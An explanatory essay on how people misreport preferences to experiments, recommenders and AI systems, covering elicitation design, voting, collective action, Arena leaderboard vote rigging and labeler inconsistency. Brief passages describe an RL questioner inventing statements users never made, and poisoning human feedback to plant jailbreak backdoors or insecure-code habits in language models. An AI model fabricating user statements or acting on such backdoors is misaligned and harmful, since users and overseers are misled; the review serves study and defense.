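An experimenter can sometimes work out a participant's true preference from an untruthful answer. A price list measures how much a participant values a gamble, such as a coin flip for $8 or nothing. One participant, Gus, values this coin flip at $4. The experimenter offers him $1 instead of the coin flip, then $2, and so on up to $7, stopping when he accepts. She then randomly picks one of the questions she asked and gives him what he chose.

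If Gus accepts $4, he gets something worth $4 to him whichever question the experimenter picks. If he holds out for $5, he has a one in five chance of getting $5 and otherwise gets the coin flip, which is worth $4 to him, so holding out is worth $4.20 on average. Holding out for $7 is worth $4.43. He does best by refusing every offer until the last. People with quite different values may do the same, so the experimenter can't tell them apart.

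Echenique and Prasad change the odds so that the last question is much less likely to count the longer the participant holds out. They prove that if the odds fall steeply enough, a participant whose true value is one of the listed amounts will overshoot by one step. Gus still lies, but if he stops at $5, the experimenter can infer that he values the coin flip at $4. For participants whose values fall between the listed amounts, stopping at $5 means a value between $3 and $5.

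The odds have to fall very steeply for the proof to work. On a scale with eight steps, each question must be less than 1/16 as likely to count as the one before, so the fifth question would count less than once in 65,000 experiments. A smaller drop would be enough for some people. For Gus, the chance would only have to fall by more than half each time. The correction also assumes that participants calculate well. If someone honestly stopped at $4, the experimenter would wrongly record $3.

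Going through the offers in order takes a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error the experimenter will tolerate. A binary search, which halves the range each time, needs only on the order of log(1/ε). Finding a value to the nearest cent on an $8 scale takes about ten questions instead of as many as 800. But if the experimenter pays for a random question, a binary search gives Gus even more to gain from lying. Suppose he answers as if the coin flip were worth $5 to him. He refuses $4, then accepts offers of $6 and $5. On average he receives (4 + 6 + 5) / 3 = $5, compared with $4 for honesty.

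To fix this, Echenique and Prasad base the payment only on the final choice, with the same steeply falling odds for higher amounts. Gus then no longer earns anything from the generous $6 offer along the way, and the one-step correction works again. However, a finer scale requires steeper odds. With one-cent steps, each step would have to cut the chance by a factor of more than 1,600.

### What honest answers cost in questions

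Echenique and Prasad also describe a general method under which honesty is always best. The experimenter lists enough types of person that everyone closely resembles one of them, then finds the best option for each type. The participant chooses between two of these options, then between the winner and a third, and so on until she has considered them all. She receives the last winner, so a lie could only eliminate an option she prefers.

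This takes as many questions as there are types, and the number of types grows exponentially with the number of traits. Six traits with ten levels each would make a million types. Echenique and Prasad don't see how to ask many fewer questions without knowing more about the structure of people's preferences.

They do find a much faster method for one problem, learning the probabilities a person gives to n possible states, such as different kinds of weather. A separate binary search for each state would take about n log(n/ε) questions, but participants can easily exploit it. If the experimenter pays for the last choice and the search ends with snow, participants gain by pretending to be almost certain of snow, whatever they think about the other states. The experimenter can't correct for this because everyone tells the same lie.

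Their alternative builds each pair of bets from a proper scoring rule. As the questions narrow down the participant's beliefs, the bets on offer come closer to the one that suits those beliefs. If she has pretended to hold different beliefs, she ends up with a bet that is worth less to her. The number of questions is on the order of

n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

where τ is the most she could gain by lying. The guarantee holds with high probability. If the error ε is what determines the number of questions, honesty multiplies it by about √n × log n, or roughly 11 for 16 states, ignoring constants. Like other scoring rules, this one works for beliefs about the weather but not for tastes.

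### Fixing the real choice before the questions start

The Prince method lets the experimenter adapt the questions freely without giving the participant a reason to lie. Before the first question, the participant draws a sealed envelope containing a choice, such as one between a mug and $4. She then answers the questions as instructions to the experimenter, who opens the envelope at the end and gives her whichever option her instructions imply. A lie can still change the later questions, but because the envelope's contents are already fixed, lying can only get her the option she likes less.

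The envelope may contain a choice that the participant's earlier answers don't settle, in which case she decides on the spot. In one adaptive experiment with 80 students in Rotterdam, the experimenters opened nine envelopes, and the students' answers settled the choice in eight. Experimenters have to guess in advance which choices the questions will cover. If participants could tell that a question was about a choice that wasn't in any envelope, they would have no reason to answer it carefully.

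DOSE can offer similar protection. After the session, the computer can draw the question that counts from all the questions it might have asked. If the participant has already answered that question, the computer uses her answer, and if not, she answers it then. Alternatively, the computer can use its estimates of her preferences to answer, on her behalf, a question she hasn't seen. In that case, answering honestly is best for her only if the computer's model of her preferences is correct.

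Chapman and colleagues thought lying was unlikely in their survey because they asked only ten questions in each part and did not explain that the questions were adaptive. There is some evidence that such lies are rare. Ray, Golovin and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)*, used 30 adaptive choices to find out which theory of risky choice best described each participant. They found that participants would have had difficulty gaining by misreporting, and saw no evidence that anyone had done so. In a ten-question version, a person who foresaw every later question would have earned only 8% more than one who picked the better option each time. Telling participants that they could exploit the sequence did not raise their average earnings.

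Gus's lie earns him about 10% more in just two rounds, but he knows a simple rule for how the prices will change. Few people could predict what a program like DOSE will ask next. That makes lying harder, but it also means participants have to take the experimenter's word that honesty is best, whereas with Prince they can see it for themselves.

### What a question reveals about other people's votes

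When several people vote, adaptive questioning can end an election early, once the remaining answers can't change the winner. But a voter may learn something from the questions about how the others voted. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Vote Elicitation* (2002) that this can give people a reason to lie that they wouldn't have with a sealed ballot.

One of their examples applies to the clinic. Dana, Eli and Farah choose between a cautious, a balanced and a brief assistant. Each approves as many as they like, the one with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties. The cautious assistant is worth 1 to Dana, the balanced one 1/4 and the brief one 0. An honest voter approves everything worth at least 1/2, so if Dana is honest, she approves only the cautious assistant. She knows that Eli is equally likely to approve only the brief assistant or only the cautious one. Farah is equally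 likely to approve only the brief one or both the brief and the balanced ones.

On a sealed ballot, Dana might consider approving the balanced assistant as well. The extra approval makes no difference if Farah approves only the brief assistant. If Farah approves two, the result depends on how Eli votes.

| Eli approves | Dana is honest | Dana adds the balanced assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Brief wins, worth 0 | Brief and balanced tie, worth 1/8 |
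| Cautious | Cautious wins, worth 1 | Cautious and balanced tie, worth 5/8 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **3/8** |

Dana doesn't know which row she is in, so honesty is her best choice. Now suppose a computer collects the votes one at a time and stops as soon as the winner is certain. The quickest order starts with Eli. If he approves the cautious assistant, the computer collects Dana's vote next, and her honest vote settles the election. If he approves the brief one, the computer collects Farah's vote next, and it collects Dana's only if Farah approves two assistants. So if Dana learns that she is third, she knows she is in the first row of the table, and she gains by adding the balanced assistant to her vote.

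Hiding how many people have voted doesn't always help, because the question itself can reveal just as much. Suppose there are two voters, Dana and Eli, and the balanced assistant is worth 3/4 to Dana. Eli always approves the balanced assistant plus either the cautious or the brief one, with equal probability. On a sealed ballot, honestly approving both the cautious and balanced assistants is worth more to Dana on average than approving only the cautious one (0.81 versus 0.79). But the quickest procedure asks her about the cautious assistant first only if Eli has approved it. If she gets that question first, she knows how he voted and can make the cautious assistant win outright by not approving the balanced one.

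To remove these extra opportunities, Conitzer and Sandholm restrict the procedure to what they call nondivulging questions. A voter's next question may depend only on her own earlier answers, though other voters' answers may affect whether she gets one. If voters also learn nothing else about the progress of the election, each can plan all her answers in advance, as she would on a sealed ballot, and the possible equilibria are the same. Voters can therefore still benefit from any lie that would have helped them on a sealed ballot. The restriction also makes elections take more questions, and keeping their progress secret is difficult, since a voter who gets her first question late in the day can guess that others have already answered.

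*Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) simulated strategic voters to test how much they would lie if they knew which candidates could still win. The voters, whose preferences came from four real datasets, compared candidates two at a time, and a Borda count decided the winner. A voter whose favorite could no longer win might, for example, falsely rank a tolerable candidate above that favorite to stop a worse one. Voters had to stay consistent, because the computer could detect an answer that contradicted earlier ones. Such lies were possible in only a small share of cases and had little effect on the winner. A program that avoided risky questions reduced lying further but needed more questions. The simulated voters lied only when it could not backfire, so bolder voters might lie more often.

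### Lying to one's own assistant

With a personal assistant, the user has no conflict with other users, and the questions usually have no value in themselves. Designers of recent adaptive assistants generally assume that users answer honestly.

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), Bose, Li and colleagues use complete profiles of many people to learn which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. Their system, CAPE, asks a new user about five of 15 possible preferences and predicts the rest. It achieved 80.8% alignment with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. The users were simulations that answered briefly from fixed, true profiles. When the simulated users gave fuller answers, the reinforcement-learning questioner made up earlier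 statements by them, and the users responded as if they had made those statements.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that questions simulated investors about their preferences. The system interprets comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows for accidental errors but not deliberate lies. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that selects survey questions to infer a user's values. It interprets the answers with models fitted to earlier respondents, which works only if the user answers in the same way they did.

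Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, also assume that answers are true. In their model, each user belongs to one of two types but may differ from that type on some features. A user's utility is the number of features the assistant gets right, minus the number of questions it asks. Suppose an email has ten features, half of users like long, polite emails, half like short, direct ones, and each user has a 10% chance of differing from their type on any given feature. With no questions, the assistant gets five features right on average. One question raises average utility to 7.4, because the answer helps the assistant guess the other nine features. A second question lowers it to 6.6, because the assistant gets only about 0.2 more features right and the question subtracts 1.

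Even in this model, a user can gain by lying. Suppose Dana likes short, direct emails but wants them to begin with a greeting, and the assistant asks only whether to include a greeting. If she says yes, it will treat her as someone who likes long, polite emails and get about eight of the other nine features wrong. If she says no, it will leave out the greeting but get about eight of the others right. Her utility is 7.1 if she lies and 0.9 if she is honest. The assistant has the same goal as Dana, but it draws the wrong conclusion from her true answer. One user in ten would be in this position, though to take advantage of it they would have to know how the assistant interprets their answers. An assistant that accepted free-form answers, as GUIDE does, could avoid the problem by letting her ask for short emails with a greeting.

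Users may also lie to finish the questions sooner. VISTA and GUIDE both stop early when they have enough information, so a user who finds the questions tedious could give typical, consistent answers.

Users have a stronger reason to lie when their answers may have other consequences. Tiwari and colleagues note that financial firms ask about risk preferences partly to comply with regulations. If an honest answer would keep an investor from buying a risky product, he may exaggerate his appetite for risk. Park and colleagues mention users who don't want to reveal their financial status. *RPS* (2026) considers people who hold back facts in legal or health consultations to protect themselves or make a good impression. The assistant there is meant to get all the information, including what the user would rather keep private, so their goals conflict.

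A shopping assistant can fully recreate the price-list problem. If it offers a discount to anyone who turns down the first price, a customer who is happy with that price can get a lower one by saying it is too high.

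## Do people misreport to steer AI systems, and how much can they move them?

A customer who turns down a good price may be teaching the shopping assistant to offer a lower one. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used five ultimatum game experiments to test whether people will give up something now to change what an AI learns. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about $3.

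### Giving up money to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments. In the first, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this with every offer. The other 103 heard nothing about training. People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group, but the two groups responded similarly to fair offers.

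These people may have hoped to earn more from a fairer AI later. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more than the control group did. The published test statistics imply a moderate gap of about 0.4 standard deviations (the typical spread among people in the same group) in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

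Participants also gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so participants might have behaved differently if rejecting offers had cost them more.

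In the 2024 experiments, which had roughly 200 to 300 participants each, the change in behavior lasted after the training ended. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that participants kept playing the same way when they came back two or three days later, although the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. The effect also remained in another experiment, in which the researchers removed the webcam icon in case people were behaving well because they felt watched.

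Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, examined whether people deliberate when they train an AI. In three new experiments, an AI learned from participants' responses to offers, and either the participants or other people would later make offers to it. Someone who wanted as much money as possible would accept low offers, both for the immediate payment and to train the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected them anyway, and the researchers concluded that people relied more on intuition than calculation. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to insist on fairness would also have rejected low offers, so the result is stronger evidence that participants weren't maximizing their own earnings than that they weren't deliberating.

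The effect may also be rarer outside the laboratory, where few people read about how a company uses their data. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most chose not to read how. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. The people who chose to read may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, a developer who collects such data will mix two groups that behave differently.

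### Is rejecting the offer a lie?

Whether people misreport depends on what the AI is supposed to learn. Suppose Gus would privately take $2 over nothing, but he thinks an AI should offer people at least $4, so he rejects $2 when an AI is learning from his answers. His rejection is misleading if the developer wants to predict which offers people will accept, and the AI will learn to offer more than necessary. But if the developer wants to know how an AI should treat people, rejecting $2 is the truthful answer and accepting it would be misleading.

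Treiman gave GovTech a similar example about driving. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual. That may be how they want the car to drive, but in a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that never ran them could be more dangerous.

A strategic answer must also serve the respondent's goals. People who trained an AI for strangers gained no money from it, so their rejections count as strategic only if they cared how the AI would treat others. Kleine Buening and colleagues' theory allows for this, since its labelers care about the final policy and not their pay. But the experiments don't show that participants had this goal. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool suggested in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences."

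The later sessions are harder to explain as strategy, because participants could no longer train an AI by rejecting offers. Treiman and colleagues think the behavior had become a habit. If so, the announcement about training affected later answers too, and a developer could not restore people's original behavior just by telling them the training was over.

### Users who train their own recommendations

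People who use a recommender, such as a music app, have a more direct reason to shape what it learns. To test whether they do, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They analyzed data from 657 people, each of whom listened to random songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personalized recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time.

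The first group pressed like or dislike 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times in the second. People who received neither message fell in between. Expecting recommendations also added 3.6 likes and dislikes and three quick skips per person. People who expected them spent less time on each song, apparently because they were sorting through music instead of enjoying it.

The messages about the algorithm had about the same effect on people who expected recommendations as on those who didn't. If participants had been adjusting their clicks only to get better recommendations, the messages should have had a larger effect on those who expected them. Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because people who heard about listening time pressed like less often, although their message hadn't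 mentioned likes. The effect of promising recommendations is better evidence of planning, since the promise didn't tell anyone which buttons to press.

However, clicking more does not necessarily mean answering falsely, since someone who presses like on every song she enjoys, instead of on a few, gives the algorithm more information without lying. The evidence of false answers comes from what participants wrote afterwards. One hated a Blink-182 song but pressed like to get more punk. Others ignored songs they enjoyed so that the app wouldn't play too many similar ones, or browsed privately to keep a passing interest out of their profile.

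About 47% of participants described behavior of this kind on real platforms, but the figure is uncertain. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behavior, which may have prompted people to report it. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they actively curated their feeds. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) instead describes users as mostly not behaving strategically and having limited ability to do so. Both could be right if many people occasionally skip a video to avoid seeing more like it, but few plan any further ahead.

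Much of this behavior helps the recommender. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2023) models a user who avoids clicking on a few unusual comedy videos she enjoys, because the platform would draw the wrong conclusion about her taste. She gets better recommendations, and the platform also does better than if she had clicked on everything she liked. Dana had the same reason to lie about wanting a greeting in her emails.

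Such answers can still give a company misleading data. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may get more likes because users are trying to push it towards something better. A company that counted those likes as approval would keep the worse algorithm.

Haupt and colleagues show that the burden of acting strategically falls more heavily on users with minority tastes. Suppose 10 of 100 users are hikers. A hiker enjoys four in five hiking videos, and anyone else enjoys one in five. The app shows each new user two hiking videos. If everyone clicks only on what they enjoy, an average of 6.4 hikers and 3.6 others will click on both, so a user who clicks on both has a 64% chance of being a hiker. A user who clicks on only one has a 10% chance. A hiker who clicks honestly has a 36% chance of not clicking on both and getting mainstream videos from then on, so she has a reason to click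 on hiking videos she doesn't like.

In Haupt and colleagues' model, minority users may also avoid mainstream videos they like, to be easier to recognize. Each user who does this makes others in the group harder to recognize, because they look more mainstream by comparison. The paper proposes giving minority tastes more weight in recommendations, choosing the first videos more carefully, and telling users that some clicks won't affect their profile, so that a hiker could watch a popular dog video without getting worse recommendations later.

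### Acting together

Majority users could also misreport on behalf of a minority. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. If everyone is truthful, majority users get their favorite items, and minority users get popular items they don't like. If majority users overrate some of the minority's favorites, the recommender learns about those items, and under certain conditions nobody gets worse recommendations. The result is theoretical and requires many people to give false ratings to benefit others.

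Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out a general theory of such efforts in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). They consider a group that agrees on how its members will change the data they supply to a platform, which then trains a model on everyone's data. A small group can have a large effect if it uses a signal that is rare in other people's data. For example, if only its members use a certain phrase, the model can learn what the phrase means only from them. The researchers tested this by training models to identify skills in tens of thousands of freelancers' resumes, and found that very small groups could steer the results.

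In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans promoting a new song. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to continue people's playlists and trained it on about a million real Spotify playlists. Each fan added the song to one playlist, and the group coordinated where to put it. They measured success by amplification, the share of other playlists for which the model recommended the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans controlled.

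| Share of playlists the fans controlled | Amplification with coordinated placement | With random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 23 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 3 |
| 0.2% | 11 | 4 |

Coordinated fans with 0.02% of the playlists, or about 200, got the song recommended for nearly 0.5% of other playlists. A different way of coordinating worked better for larger groups. With 2% of the playlists, fans got the model to recommend their song for around a fifth of all playlists, an amplification of about 10.

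Baumann and Mendler-Dünner don't regard this as an attack, because the fans barely changed their playlists, other listeners' recommendations stayed about as good, and no particular artist lost much. But they acknowledge that an already popular artist, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. They found no sign of such coordination in the real playlists, which dated from 2010 to 2017, as no song had the unusually high ratio of recommendations to appearances that it would produce.

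People do try to steer algorithms in real life. In 2021, Bloomberg reported on DoorDash drivers whose #DeclineNow campaign urged others to turn down low-paying deliveries so that the company's algorithm would raise its offers. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a news story from the same year about Taylor Swift fans who shared tips for making her old *Fearless* album disappear when she released a new recording of it. These cases show that people coordinate, but not how much they changed what the algorithms did.

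*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) also lists free-riding among the long-standing problems of coordination. A driver who keeps accepting low-paying deliveries while others decline them earns money now and still benefits if pay goes up. Rival groups may also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) offers a first theory of how the result depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their goals align.

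### How few votes can change a leaderboard

Public leaderboards give some people a strong reason to misreport, because AI companies benefit when their models rank highly. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-studied case. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes from a set of Arena's data, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in both removed votes the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model.

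Such upsets count heavily in Bradley-Terry scores. If a model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, one loss lowers its score by 19 times as much as one win raises it. The top two models were also nearly tied, so their order could change even though their scores barely changed. Nothing suggests that the two votes were dishonest. An attacker couldn't delete other people's votes and would have to add new ones.

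Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated how many votes it would take to manipulate Arena's leaderboard. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but the researchers could tell with over 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written a reply. They then used historical votes and an offline copy of the leaderboard to simulate an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared.

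| Model to move into first place | Starting rank | False votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The Gemini model already had about 20,000 votes. If a model has won 60% of 20,000 contests, 700 more wins raise its share to 61.4%, which can be enough to pass a close rival. With 200,000 earlier contests, the same 700 wins would raise it by only 0.14 percentage points. More honest votes reduce the effect of a fixed number of dishonest ones, but they don't help much if the leading models are almost tied.

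The attacker had to submit about 65 prompts for each useful vote because the chosen model seldom appeared. That many prompts from a single account would be easy to notice. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could waste far fewer prompts. Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the chosen model's rank, most obviously by lowering a rival's score. In simulations with 1.7 million historical votes and 129 models, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places on average if the attacker voted in every contest, compared with about four if the attacker voted only in contests involving that model. Min and colleagues found that even hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank.

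These figures come from conditions that favored the attacker, who always knew which models were competing. The models also started well below the top, where gaining ten places might mean moving from 92nd to 82nd. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 historical votes, the attacker had to guess the models' identities, and the average gain was three to five places.

Min and colleagues tested three defenses:

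- Suspending accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker could avoid this by varying the votes.
- Looking for accounts whose votes differed from normal patterns caught some attacks. It usually missed an attacker who mixed in some ordinary votes, which cost little of the gain.
- Discarding votes for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning still left gains of six or seven places.

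The last defense also discards honest votes. If one model would normally win 75% of its contests against another, the filter removes the 25% in which people sincerely preferred the other model, which makes the first look better than it is.

Both teams told Arena about the problem before publishing, Huang and colleagues in August 2024 and Min and colleagues in September. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, checks for malicious users and a filter for replies that revealed a model's name. Working with Huang and colleagues, it began adding logins and a test to tell humans from bots. These measures mainly make it harder for one person to vote from many accounts.

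Arena said in the January 2025 paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. That is some reassurance about crude attacks, but a careful attacker would leave few traces, and the commercial value of a high rank has grown since then. All the successful attacks in these two papers were simulated.

### Feedback that changes the model for everyone

Rigged leaderboard votes change a model's reputation, but false feedback can also change how a model behaves towards other users if a developer trains on it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, showed in laboratory experiments that one user could do this using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. After training on the clicks, models were more likely to repeat a made-up fact or write insecure code, even for people who had not asked for either. The researchers ran the training themselves rather than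 testing a company's product, where filters and other users' feedback might have changed the result.

The hidden backdoor that worried Casper and colleagues can be planted, though not easily. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained models on comparisons that an attacker had partly corrupted. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons made the reward model much worse at recognizing harmful replies that contained the trigger, but the attacker had to corrupt about 5% for the backdoor to survive the whole RLHF process. One member of the public would struggle to submit that many comparisons, but a paid labeler could do it much more easily. If the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT had shared the comparisons equally, two of them would have supplied about 5%.

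The best-known case in a deployed system is Microsoft's Tay, which Twitter users deliberately taught to be offensive. Tay learned from the public with few safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how easily someone could corrupt a modern chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 update to ChatGPT is more recent evidence that user feedback can make a widely used model worse, but this did not require anyone to lie.

### What about paid labelers?

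None of these experiments studied the people AI companies pay to compare replies. The closest substitutes are the online workers in the studies by Treiman, Cen, Haupt and their colleagues. These workers also did short tasks for modest pay, and some changed their answers once they knew what an algorithm would learn from them.

RLHF labelers always know that they are training an AI, so this effect could be present in all of their work, but most prompts are about subjects they have no reason to care about. A labeler with strong views on abortion or gun control might slant her answers on that topic and follow the instructions everywhere else, so that her overall record would look normal.

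A company couldn't tell from the labels alone whether a labeler was exaggerating her political views or meant what she said. Comparing her answers with her colleagues' wouldn't be enough, because even InstructGPT's trained labelers often disagreed with each other, and people sincerely disagree about politics more than about most subjects.

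## How do the system's questions shape what people answer?

A labeler who isn't trying to steer a model can still give a misleading answer, because the question itself may prompt it. Survey researchers and psychologists had found several ways this happens long before anyone trained a chatbot on people's ratings.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Between 1956 and 1960, researchers interviewed the same Americans three times about issues such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The political scientist Philip Converse analyzed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 that coin flips would have produced. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random.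 Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

People may answer a question even when they have no opinion, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. In a survey that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that never existed. A labeler who has to pick one of two replies may have no way to report that they have no preference.

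### Preferences formed while answering

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence of this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. One bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a one in three chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safe bet but, when asked what they would sell each bet for, put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this every time they had chosen the safe bet.

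Naming a price for a bet draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are in dollars, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking for either method to reveal. If so, a developer who collects star ratings could get the opposite ranking from one who collects comparisons of the same replies.

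Framing means describing the same options in different words. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When the researchers described the same outcome as 400 deaths, 22% chose it.

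The order of questions also affects answers. In a 1948 survey, 36% of Americans said that the United States should let in reporters from communist countries. The figure was 73% among those who had just answered whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters. The earlier question presumably made them think about fairness, so their answers may have been more considered.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's answers to shift toward a number they have just seen. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth. Some later experiments found much weaker anchoring.

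### Do labelers' ratings record preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether labelers' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Scores for the same item vary widely, and the item gives no reason to have a preference | Drop it or give it less weight |
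| Constructed preference | Scores change when only the wording does | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Scores make no sense, such as a high one for a reply that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen the labelers |
| Genuine preference | Scores are stable and fit the person's related answers and behavior | Train on it |

To tell them apart, a developer can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the replies, or ask several questions about the same value. The paper estimates that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. But none of these tests would reveal that one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive, since both would answer consistently.

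Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies during conversations. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

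These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They also relied partly on their own judgment of whether anyone could care about the content, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. But PRISM showed people replies from several models side by side at the start of a conversation, so a 10 might have meant "the worst of these." The paper's broader count for PRISM, 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, is harder to interpret because only 65 of the 136 involved the same reply twice, and giving different replies different scores is not inconsistent.

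In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. It includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

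Averaging many people's ratings would remove some of these differences but not others. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost equal (48 and 49). For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65, so people in a larger sample would still have rated one wording as more harmful.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are dropped

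Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each person in PluriHarms an inconsistency score, which compares how much the person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. The paper's summary describes this as a shift caused by filtering, but if the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall average by only half the gap, about 6.6 points.

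The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and counting a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%, and the 18.6% figure seems to include both sets of changes. Even 11% would matter for a safety dataset, but the researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

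The inconsistency score may also penalize careful people. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about how to help a friend. The second rater's scores vary more within the theme, so she seems less consistent, even though she read the prompts more closely. Her average harm rating is also lower, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

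### Inconsistent answers from people with preferences

A person can change her answer and still have a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone whose utilities for two replies differ by 1 picks her favorite 73% of the time. If she makes the same comparison twice, her answers will agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a labeler who picks one reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on.

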